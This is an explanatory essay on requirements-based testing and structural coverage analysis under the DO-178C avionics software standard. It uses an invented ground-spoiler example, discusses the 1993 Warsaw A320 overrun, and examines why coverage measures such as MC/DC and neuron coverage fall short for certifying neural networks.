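# Requirements-based testing in DO-178C and the assurance of learned systems

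## Writing tests from requirements under DO-178C

DO-178C, whose full title is *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the standard by which civil aviation authorities judge the software on board an aircraft. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it in December 2011, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, issued the same text a month later as ED-12C. The standard describes the objectives a developer must meet, activities that would meet them, and the records that prove it. Testing supplies a large part of those records, and engineers must write each test from a statement of what the software must do, never from the code.

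### Standing and software levels

DO-178 was first published in 1982, revised in 1985 and completely rewritten as DO-178B in December 1992 (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE worked from March 2005 to November 2011 to update DO-178B. The resulting DO-178C corrects errors, closes some gaps and adds supplements for particular techniques, but keeps the 1992 approach. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), this is because DO-178B already struck a good balance between effort and confidence, and the aim was to improve it "without raising the bar".

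Regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013 and restated their position together in 2017. The Federal Aviation Administration published an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a matching document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both accept DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. A company that chooses DO-178C must satisfy every objective for its software level. In Europe, a company that takes another route must convince EASA that the result is equally safe.

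The FAA still lets a company develop new software with its old DO-178B processes, provided that they have no known deficiencies, have not changed significantly and have already produced certified software at the same level or a higher one. The company may not declare that this software satisfies DO-178C. A DO-178D seems some way off, because the drafts EUROCAE lists for 2029 and 2030 are revisions of supporting documents, not of ED-12C itself.

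The software level, from A to E, determines how much work a developer has to do. Engineers set the level in a separate process, the system safety assessment, based on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The level also determines which requirements need tests. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code from them. The last column below follows *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C* (Chen, 2023).

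| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Requirements that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | High-level and low-level |
| B | Hazardous | High-level and low-level |
| C | Major | High-level and low-level |
| D | Minor | High-level only |
| E | No safety effect | None (DO-178C has no objectives for level E) |

DO-178C contains no safety analysis. Holloway reconstructs the reasoning in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. If the requirements that reach the software team include everything necessary for safety, then software that meets them is safe, and the team only has to show that the software is correct. But Holloway and Graydon point out that if the requirements overlook a hazardous state, a team that follows DO-178C may well implement bad requirements correctly. Assigning the wrong software level is also dangerous, because developing software that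 could bring down an aircraft only to level D makes critical errors more likely to be introduced and to remain.

### From system requirement to code

Take an invented example, the ground spoilers of an airliner. These are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown and destroy the lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Spoilers that rose in flight could cause a crash, so suppose that the safety assessment puts their software at level A. The system requirement might be that the aircraft sheds its lift promptly after landing and at no other time. From this the software team develops a high-level requirement:

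> Command the ground spoilers to deploy when they are armed AND (there is weight on the wheels OR wheel speed is above 72 knots).

High-level requirements describe behaviour at the boundary between the software and the rest of the system, according to *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (Electronic Design, 2014). The low-level requirements for the spoilers would specify the three input signals, the output, the resolution of the wheel speed (whole knots, for example) and how often the software evaluates the condition. A programmer then writes the code from the low-level requirements.

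Recorded links join each step to the next, and people must be able to follow them in both directions. An auditor can trace down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented or tested, and up from any piece of code or test to find the requirement it serves. The links seldom form a neat tree, because a high-level requirement may need several low-level ones, each of which may also serve other high-level requirements. Romanski's company, Verocel, attaches a written explanation wherever the connection is not obvious, because auditors kept asking for one. All of this assumes that someone can look at a piece of the software and tell what it is for. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider this practically impossible for the weights of a neural network.

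### Why the code is the wrong source for a test

Suppose the programmer mistakenly writes "at least 72 knots" where the requirement is "above 72 knots". A test engineer or a tool then writes a test from the code, using an input of exactly 72 knots and recording "deploy" as the correct answer because that is what the code does. The test passes, and the fault goes into service.

Romanski calls the practice tempting because low-level requirements are so close to the code and vendors sell tools that generate tests from code structure. He thinks the engineers who review projects on the regulator's behalf should reject it outright. The wording of DO-178C leaves a little room for doubt, however, because it defines a test case as a set of inputs, execution conditions and expected results for a particular objective, and one of its two examples of an objective is to exercise a particular path through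 the program. *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), by a user group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and RTCA, says in response that all test cases at levels A to D should come from requirements. The paper has no official force, but its main argument is good: level D requires test cases but no measurement of code structure.

Following the rule takes a lot of work. In *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics*, Sun, Brain and colleagues from Oxford, Rolls-Royce and two other companies estimate that low-level tests take an average of two days per function. For 250,000 lines of code, in functions of 25 lines, they estimate 50 person-years. That seems low, because two days for each of 10,000 functions is 20,000 days, or about 90 person-years of normal working weeks. The paper also mentions a general view that low-level testing has relatively little value.

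To fix this, they automated the writing of the tests without using the code. Engineers expressed each requirement as formal conditions that must hold before and after a function runs. A model checker, a program that searches systematically for inputs satisfying such conditions, then generated the tests from those conditions alone. This follows the rule because the expected results still come from the requirement.

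### Normal-range tests

Testing starts with inputs inside their normal ranges. An engineer divides each input's values into classes that the software should treat alike, picks a value from each class, and adds values at the edges, where errors tend to occur. According to Sun and colleagues, engineers usually test just below, on and just above each limit. For requirements that involve time or modes of operation, Chen adds runs over several cycles and transitions between states.

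The spoiler requirement has three conditions: armed, weight on wheels, and speed above 72 knots. Each test can be written as three letters, one for each condition in that order, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheel speed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | 40 knots | Deploy |
| TFT | Yes | No | 73 knots | Deploy |
| FTF | No | Yes | 40 knots | No command |
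| TFF | Yes | No | 72 knots | No command |

The engineer fills in the last column before anyone runs the software. At levels A and B, someone independent of the developer must show that the program complies with its low-level requirements.

TTF and TFT show that either trigger is enough on its own. FTF shows that weight on the wheels does not deploy unarmed spoilers. TFF tests the boundary at 72 knots. The spoilers should stay down because 72 is not above 72, so code that mistakenly uses "at least 72" fails this test. An engineer who tests on both sides of the limit would also run TFF at 71 knots, which would catch the more unusual mistake of typing "not equal to 72".

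The requirement states when the software must deploy the spoilers, but not that it must not deploy them at other times. Two of the expected results assume that it must not. Nobody is likely to dispute this assumption for spoilers, but DO-178C calls for unambiguous requirements, and a careful engineer would ask for the wording "when, and only when".

In DO-178B, a note tied the number of tests for a logical requirement of this kind to the software level and the measure of code coverage. Pothon explains that the note could lead people to design their tests around the code's structure, so the committee rewrote it as a question and answer and moved it to DO-248C, a companion document of clarifications.

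### A robustness test with no right answer

Robustness tests give the software abnormal inputs, such as out-of-range values or signals from a broken sensor. DO-178C includes a note that these tests must come from requirements, because some people working under DO-178B had taken them to be an addition to requirements-based tests.

So let the wheel-speed sensor fail, with the spoilers armed and no weight on the wheels. The signal arrives with a flag that marks it as invalid. The engineer who sets up this test gets as far as the last column and has nothing to put there, because the requirement covers speeds above 72 knots and speeds that are not, and an unknown speed could be either. (With weight on the wheels there would be no difficulty. The software should then deploy the spoilers whatever the speed.)

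Running the code shows how it handles an invalid speed, but not whether that response is correct. The programmer may have replaced invalid speeds with zero as a precaution, which keeps the spoilers down, but that is one programmer's guess about a decision that affects the whole aircraft. If the software treats an unknown speed as low, an aircraft that touches down lightly may keep its lift as it rolls along the runway. If it treats the speed as high, the spoilers may deploy in the air. Pothon notes that, according to DO-248C, defensive programming does not remove the need for a requirement that specifies the correct response to abnormal inputs.

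Chen says to add the missing information to the requirement before writing the test. The new wording does not follow from the system requirement, so it is a derived requirement, and the software team has to pass it back to the system engineers for their safety assessment. Suppose they settle on "treat an invalid wheel speed as not above 72 knots". The test's expected result is then no command. Trying to write the test was the most useful step, because it exposed the gap before the software ran.

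### Checking the tests against the requirements

Once the tests are written, an analyst checks that every requirement has enough of them. This is requirements coverage analysis, which Holloway distinguishes from structural coverage analysis, a later search for code that the tests never ran. In the procedure Chen describes, the analyst takes each requirement in turn, follows its trace links to its tests, and lists everything in the requirement that needs testing, such as normal functions, branches, boundaries and abnormal values. The analyst then confirms that at least one test covers each item and writes new tests for any that are not covered.

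People usually have to do this by hand, and the links alone can mislead them. The links for the spoilers lead to four normal-range tests and a robustness test, which looks adequate. The analyst finds the gap only by comparing the requirement with the tests. Arming is supposed to control both triggers. The FTF test shows that unarmed spoilers stay down when there is weight on the wheels, but no test shows that they stay down when the wheels are turning fast.

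That is intended behaviour, and it matters on every take-off, when the spoilers are not armed and the wheels turn at well over 72 knots. It is easy to get wrong in the C language, where AND binds more tightly than OR. Leaving out the brackets gives (armed AND weight on wheels) OR speed above 72 knots. The faulty program passes all four normal-range tests and the robustness test, but it would raise the spoilers during the take-off run. One more test exposes the fault. Its inputs are FFT at 120 knots, representing an aircraft that has just left the ground, and the expected result is no command.

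## Measuring code coverage and resolving the gaps

Comparing tests with requirements can reveal a missing test, but it can't reveal code that no requirement calls for. To find such code, the team reruns its requirements-based tests and records which parts of the program they exercise. A tool usually records this through small probes inserted in the code. Because the probes alter the program, teams normally run the same tests on the original as well and compare the results (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*).

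### Three measures of coverage

The measures differ in how thoroughly tests must exercise decisions. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, such as the rule for deploying the spoilers. A condition is one of its parts, such as "armed".

| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement at least once | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false, and use every point of entry and exit | A, B |
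| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Achieve decision coverage, and show that each condition can by itself change the outcome | A |

Level D has no structural coverage objective. Levels A to C also require tests of data coupling and control coupling, the ways one component affects another through shared data or by triggering its execution. A function can pass every test in isolation and still read a shared value before another function has updated it. Romanski told Electronic Design that Verocel therefore tests even single functions inside the complete linked program.

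Compilers complicate the measurement because they can turn one line of source code into several machine instructions, including branches. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the machine-level statements. Teams may measure coverage of either the source code or the machine code, but level A software needs extra verification if the compiler adds instructions that are not traceable to the source.

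No level requires testing every combination of conditions. The tutorial reports that the software in five level A avionics units contained 20,256 logical expressions. About 81% of these had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations of 36 independent inputs would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, while MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests.

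### The spoiler tests under each measure

Suppose the programmer has implemented the spoiler requirement correctly:

```
if (armed && (weight_on_wheels || wheel_speed > 72))
    deploy_spoilers();
```

Without the boundary test, TFF, the remaining normal-range tests are TTF, TFT and FTF. The first two execute the deploy command, so statement coverage is complete. The decision is true in the first two tests and false in the third, so decision coverage is also complete.

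But the same three tests would pass if the programmer had written only `if (armed)`. That program would raise the spoilers as soon as the pilots armed them, possibly on the approach.

Measuring MC/DC reveals the weakness. TTF and FTF differ only in arming and have opposite results, which shows that arming independently affects the result. No pair shows this for weight on wheels or wheel speed. Restoring TFF supplies both missing pairs, since it differs from TTF only in weight on wheels and from TFT only in wheel speed. Four tests now achieve full MC/DC, whereas testing every combination would take eight.

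Now suppose the program also contains these lines:

```
if (maintenance_mode)
    deploy_spoilers();
```

No requirement mentions a maintenance mode, so no requirements-based test switches it on, and the second line never runs. Statement coverage is enough to expose this gap. But if the programmer had instead added `|| maintenance_mode` to the end of the original decision, the tests would run every statement and make the decision both true and false, so the coverage analysis required at level B would show no gap. Only MC/DC would reveal that `maintenance_mode` had never changed the outcome. This is a good reason to require MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic.

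### Four explanations for a gap

A gap in coverage starts an investigation. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible findings.

The simplest coverage gap is a missing test, like the one for TFF. The engineer closes it by going back to the requirement and writing the test from it.

The maintenance branch may exist because mechanics need to raise the panels for inspection, which the programmer knew but nobody wrote down. In that case, a requirement is missing. The team writes one, sends it to the system engineers as a derived requirement, and then tests it. The safety assessment would have to establish what prevents maintenance mode from being switched on in flight.

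If nobody needs the branch, it is extraneous code, a category that includes dead code. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, advises removing it. NASA accepts that a project may instead leave such code untested, but suggests making sure it cannot run accidentally. For the spoilers, removal is better, since one corrupted flag could otherwise raise them in flight.

The last possibility is deactivated code, which the developer included intentionally but which runs only in certain configurations. The maintenance branch might serve another aircraft model that shares the software. The branch can then stay, but the team has to make sure that nothing activates it on this model.

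The investigation sometimes also reveals an ordinary coding error. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement for "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means that exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer types B in place of the first A in the code. All four accepted tests pass, but they do not achieve MC/DC on the faulty code. An engineer who returns to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong letter.

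### Why executing the line is not enough

A tester under pressure could close the maintenance gap in minutes by switching the mode on, watching the spoilers deploy and recording "deploy" as the expected result. The test would pass and coverage would reach 100%, but the program would still contain a function that nobody had asked for or assessed for safety.

Under the official clarifications to DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, code counts as exercised only if someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. The rule against writing tests from code also applies to tests added to close a coverage gap. According to the clarifications, tests written from code cannot find a requirement that nobody implemented.

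### Experiments on coverage as a target

Tools can now automatically generate tests that reach high coverage, which may encourage testers to treat coverage as the goal. Gay, Staats and colleagues studied this practice in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, using seven systems: four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 faulty versions of each system, called mutants, by inserting or replacing a single operator or variable.

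The experiment used coverage both as a target for generating tests and as a check on tests generated at random. For the first, a model checker generated tests specifically to satisfy MC/DC. For the second, the researchers generated 1,000 random tests and kept a smaller set with the same coverage as all 1,000. They compared each set with purely random tests of the same total length. The table gives the median percentage of mutants caught when the tests checked only the system's outputs.

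| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same length | Random, selected for MC/DC | Random, same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
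| Pump alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

On all four avionics systems, tests generated for MC/DC caught fewer faults than random tests. The generator produced only what MC/DC required, which meant short tests that left most inputs at their default values, so a fault could corrupt an internal value without the error reaching an output. Using coverage as a check gave slightly better results than random testing, although the difference for the first cockpit display could be due to chance.

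The result was reversed on the other three systems, where generated tests did far better than random ones. Much of these systems' behaviour appears only after a particular sequence of inputs, which random tests seldom produce. The generated tests still missed more than half of the mutants. A stricter measure, observable MC/DC, also requires the effect of each condition to reach something the test checks. Tests generated for it caught 90.5% of the mutants in the first cockpit display, up from 18.6%.

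The infusion manager also had seven real faults, mostly features the developers had forgotten or situations the specification left unclear. A median of 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed on the faulty program, compared with 27.3% of the random tests. On mutants of the same system, however, the MC/DC tests had done almost three times as well as the random ones. Mutants are therefore a doubtful substitute for faults of omission, and Alblwi, Ayad and Mili (2024), in *Mutation Coverage is not Strongly Correlated with Mutation Coverage*, question their reliability more generally.

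Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, also used mutants. They drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developers' tests for five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. Sets with higher coverage caught more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was only low to moderate. For one program, a date and time library, controlling for size reduced the correlation from at least 0.80 to about zero. The type of coverage made little difference. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that the MC/DC requirement for aircraft software may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

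That conclusion goes further than their data. They measured a criterion related to MC/DC, and even the developers' full test suites reached only 9% to 70% coverage by that criterion. Developers of Level A software have to account for every gap. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that earlier studies found a relationship only at very high coverage. They reply that this would be of no use to most developers, but avionics developers have to reach that level of coverage.

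### The case for coverage as a check

Defenders of MC/DC make a more basic reply that nobody should expect it to find bugs. Hayhurst and colleagues list that expectation among the common misunderstandings of the standard. They say that requirements-based tests show that the intended functions work, while coverage analysis shows whether those tests were thorough and whether the program contains anything else. Neither experiment planted an extra function like the maintenance mode, so neither measured how well coverage analysis detects one.

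The critics accept part of this. Inozemtseva and Holmes call coverage useful for finding under-tested parts of a program, and Gay and colleagues recommend applying it after the tests exist. They also cite an evaluation by Dupuy and Leveson in which MC/DC improved tests that engineers had derived from the required functions, an approach closer to DO-178C practice than random testing is.

The defence is sound, but it limits what a developer can claim. Coverage of 100% means that the tests left no code out, but it is little evidence of how good those tests are. The defence also leaves open whether MC/DC is worth the extra cost over decision coverage. In an industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen reported in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers thought it was not, calling the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Gay and colleagues expect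 some companies to generate tests for coverage anyway, because the tools exist and the savings are attractive.

### Faults that full coverage misses

Tests can achieve full MC/DC and still miss an error. TFF completes MC/DC at any speed that is not above 72 knots, so an engineer could run it at 40. A program that mistakenly used "at least 72" instead of "above 72" would then pass every test with full coverage, because MC/DC does not require a test at exactly 72.

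The missing brackets described earlier are a worse case, because the four normal-range tests that do not catch them still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty decision. Only the extra FFT test exposes the fault, and coverage analysis would not have shown that this test was needed.

Chilenski and Kurtz (2007), in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Handbook*, written for the FAA, explain that requirements coverage analysis generally finds functions that nobody implemented, while structural coverage analysis generally finds functions that nobody specified. Neither analysis can find a function that is missing from both the requirements and the code. In the example of the failed wheel-speed sensor, if the programmer had ignored the "invalid" flag, every requirement would still have had a test and every line of code would still have been executed.

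A wrong requirement is harder still, because the code and the tests both follow it faithfully.

### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing two of the 70 people on board. The A320's spoiler logic resembled the invented example. Once the pilots had selected the ground spoilers, the spoilers extended if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required both shock absorbers to be compressed, and the crew could not override either rule.

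The crew had heard a warning of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind. The aircraft touched down on its right wheels, 770 metres along the runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. At that speed the wings still carried most of the weight, and the left landing gear did not register contact for another nine seconds. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, concludes that the tyres were sliding on a film of water and so never reached the required speed.

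For those nine seconds the spoilers were armed and the weight and speed conditions were both false, which is TFF in the notation of the example. The software gave no command, which is the expected result for TFF. Full MC/DC on such a decision would have included a test of this combination, and the test would have passed.

The rule was strict for good reason, and it was only one of several causes of the accident. The Polish investigators attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions after the wind shear warning, and said that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the operating manual had affected those actions. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, three of the main tyres were worn, and the tower's wind data arrived late.

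Leyman estimated how far the aircraft would have travelled if each factor had been different. It would have stopped after 2,745 metres without the delay to the brakes and spoilers, and after 2,700 without the excess airspeed, both just within the runway's length of about 2,800 metres. He saw no point in singling out one cause, but he criticised the margin. The logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, and Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20, which left 3 knots to spare in gusty winds. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Airbus later added logic to reduce some of the lift immediately on touchdown.

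## Applying the same checks to a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together, usually with a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function, ReLU, turns a negative total into zero and leaves any other total unchanged. The result goes to the neurons in the next layer. The code for this is short and generic, and the same few loops could recognise runway signs or predict an aircraft's path, depending on the weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on example data, and developers freeze them before flight.

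Engineers can still run requirements-based tests on such a program, as they would for the spoilers, but tracing a requirement to individual parts of the program is difficult. In the spoiler code, an auditor can point to `wheel_speed > 72` and name the requirement behind it. A single weight in the middle of a network contributes to many outputs and has no requirement of its own, so Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

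Without the trace, code coverage is also almost meaningless, because executing a line shows little unless someone checks the result against a requirement. The loops in a network trace to something like "multiply each input by its weight and add", and a single input is enough to confirm that they do this.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a requirement asks for the size of the difference between two sensor readings, |x1 − x2|, where both readings lie between 0 and 1. A network with two neurons can compute this exactly:

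- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- output = h1 + h2

A programmer would normally write the calculation as loops, which work for any number of neurons:

```
output = 0
for each neuron j:
    total = 0
    for each input i:
        total = total + weight[j][i] * x[i]
    if total < 0:
        total = 0
    output = output + output_weight[j] * total
```

The engineer tests the input (0.8, 0.2), for which the requirement specifies an output of 0.6. The total is 0.6 for the first neuron and −0.6 for the second, so the `if` condition is false for the first and true for the second. Both loops run and finish. This one test executes every statement and produces both outcomes of every decision. Since each decision has only one condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC, which DO-178C requires only for level A.

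If the output weight of h2 changes from 1 to −5, the test still gives 0.6, because h2 is zero for this input, and the coverage is still 100%. But the input (0.2, 0.8) now gives −3 instead of 0.6. Code coverage cannot reveal the fault because the code has not changed.

Ordinary programs can contain wrong numbers too. A programmer might type 27 instead of 72 in the spoiler code, and full coverage would not necessarily reveal the error, though a reviewer could find it by comparing the number with the requirement. A reviewer could also check the two-neuron network with a little algebra, but nobody can work out what each weight should be in a network with millions of them.

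### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) showed in *DeepXplore* how little code coverage reveals about real networks. They ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malware. The inputs always executed every line of the code but never activated more than 33.1% of the neurons. In the largest network, an image classifier with 94,059 neurons, they activated 0.3%.

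DeepXplore therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. No requirement determines this threshold, though it greatly affects the measured coverage.

With a threshold of zero, neuron coverage helps with the example. The input (0.8, 0.2) activates h1 but not h2, so coverage is 50%. To activate h2, the engineer needs an input in which x2 is larger, such as (0.2, 0.8). The required output for this input is 0.6, but the faulty network outputs −3, so the test fails. The coverage gap has led the engineer to a test that exposes the fault, which is how coverage is meant to work under DO-178C.

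But suppose the output weight is 1 again and the fault is in h1, which is now max(0, 2·x1 − 5·x2). The input (0.8, 0.2) gives 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6, so the test passes. The input (0.2, 0.8) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.6, so that test also passes. The two tests achieve 100% neuron coverage, but the input (0.9, 0) gives 1.8 instead of 0.9.

When x1 is larger than x2, the network is wrong unless x1 is exactly four times x2, so almost any extra test in that region would expose the fault. But neuron coverage gives the engineer no reason to run one. Code coverage also didn't reveal the boundary at 72 knots, but the engineer knew to test there because the boundary appeared in the requirement, whereas the 2 and the 5 appear only in the network's weights.

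Pei and colleagues had evidence that tests with higher neuron coverage are likely to be more varied. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, compared with 45.9 for images of two different digits.

Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, searches for inputs on which separately trained networks disagree. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, towards a guardrail, after the tool darkened the image slightly. Adding neuron coverage as a goal of the search moved the generated images 7% to 30% further from the originals, which Pei and colleagues took as a sign of diversity, but the tool also found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. They argue that the number of disagreements is a poor measure because small changes to one image can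 produce many versions of the same fault.

They also retrained three digit-recognition networks with 100 of the generated images, and accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. (An adversarial image is one altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer.) This is a practical benefit, but coverage may not be the cause, because the tool was also searching for disagreements.

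### An imitation of MC/DC

Full neuron coverage is also too easy to reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that a few inputs from the training data can be enough. It proposes four stricter criteria based on MC/DC. These criteria treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest criterion to MC/DC. For each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, the engineer needs two inputs between which both neurons' totals change sign, while the totals of all the other neurons in the earlier layer keep theirs. A second criterion, value-sign coverage, deals with cases where the later neuron's total changes sign although no total in the earlier layer does.

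Sign-sign coverage is supposed to show that one neuron independently affects another, but in the paper's worked example it does not. From the first input to the second, the earlier neuron's output falls from 0.4 to 0 and the later neuron's total falls from 0.8 to −14. The weight connecting them is 2, so the earlier neuron accounts for only 0.8 of the fall, which would not make the total negative. The other 14 comes from a neighbouring neuron whose output rises from 0 to 2 and whose weight is −7. This neighbour counts as unchanged under the criterion because its total is not negative for either input.

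MC/DC can isolate the effect of one condition by keeping the others the same, because each condition can only be true or false. Keeping the signs of the other neurons the same does not isolate one neuron, because their values can still change greatly.

### Evidence on fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes found that larger test sets have higher coverage in Java programs, and studies of neuron coverage found the same. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, demonstrated this with a measure that divides each neuron's output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach. A set of 5,000 ordinary photographs covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs raised this to 64.50%, while adding 5,000 adversarial images instead raised it to 63.83%. Earlier researchers might have taken the increase from the adversarial images alone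 as proof that the measure detects faults.

Chen and colleagues therefore compared sets of equal size in their main experiment. They used nine combinations of network and dataset, and mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. In general, none of the five neuron-based measures had even a moderate positive correlation with the share of inputs that the network got wrong. They left out the MC/DC-like criteria because these take too long to compute for large networks.

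Surprise coverage did better. It measures how widely the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar, based on how much the network's internal activity differs from its activity on the training data. One version correlated at least moderately with errors in more than half of the nine combinations. A later survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), reports other studies that found the same contrast. However, surprise coverage measures the data more than the program's structure, so it is a poor replacement for a search for unintended functions.

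Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* and found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with a score for how well a network resists small changes to its input. This result provides little evidence about whether coverage identifies good tests, because they ran the same test images on every network that used a given dataset. In a more relevant experiment, they retrained networks with adversarial images added to the training data, and found that larger increases in coverage generally did not go with larger improvements in robustness. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, obtained a similar result when they retrained networks on tests generated for coverage, according to *Revisiting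 Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues reported the most damaging result for coverage as a target in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified algorithms that generate adversarial images so that the images would also raise neuron coverage. In most of their experiments, higher coverage meant fewer defects found, less natural images and a narrower range of outputs. An earlier short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), suggests why the first results looked so good. The tools were searching for adversarial inputs, and that search probably found the faults regardless of coverage.

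Some researchers still see a use for measures based on a network's structure. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the parts of the network that matter most, and reports that this helps to judge how varied a set of tests is. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl) argues that testing gives more assurance when it combines such measures with others that do not depend on structure.

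A more basic defence is that these studies measure coverage against the wrong standard. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that coverage differs from the ability to find faults. A test set containing only extreme cases may find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. They also criticise the field's reliance on adversarial images, since developers make many other kinds of mistake and nobody has assembled a comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

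This argument resembles the defence of MC/DC as a check on tests, and it is right about the studies. But coverage is useful for checking ordinary code because an engineer can find out what a gap means. If a neuron never activates, the engineer usually has no requirement to consult and cannot tell whether the neuron holds an unintended function or does nothing important. The missing test for h2 was easy to write only because anyone can read what h2 computes.

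Newer measures have not solved this, and some create new problems. Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage, a measure from 2023 that uses the spread of the neurons' outputs and so needs no threshold. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though there are more tests. The measure's designers therefore ignore any test that lowers coverage, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest result was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

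### The argument for level D

Dmitriev and colleagues instead accept that the checks fail and look for a software level that does not require them. They consider only networks trained on labelled examples, with weights that stay fixed in operation.

The argument depends on having system engineers train the network and hand the finished model to the software team. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, lets a model serve as the low-level requirements if programmers can write code from it directly. A trained network qualifies because it is a series of simple arithmetic operations. The engineers' original written requirements then serve as the high-level requirements.

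At level D, the developer must trace the high-level requirements to the system requirements and test the software against them with both normal and abnormal inputs. The usual methods work for this because the requirements are ordinary text. Level D omits the objectives that a network cannot meet, which concern low-level requirements and structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues also reviewed the related standards for hardware and whole systems, and they conclude that a network can meet every level D objective.

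Dmitriev and colleagues do not treat a network's weights as parameter data items. DO-178C uses this category for files of values, such as configuration tables, that change what the software does without changing its executable code. A file of weights appears to fit, but Level D requires a parameter data item to be correct and complete, which means verifying "all behavior of the Executable Object Code" that results from its contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small set of values but impossible for a large network.

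This is the weakest step in the argument. The weights have the same effect whether they are in a separate file or inside the program, and an objective being hard to meet is a poor reason to decide that it does not apply. A better reason would be that the weights are part of the design, and the developer fixes them together with the code and never changes them separately. A regulator might accept that reason, but it would not help anyone understand how the weights behave.

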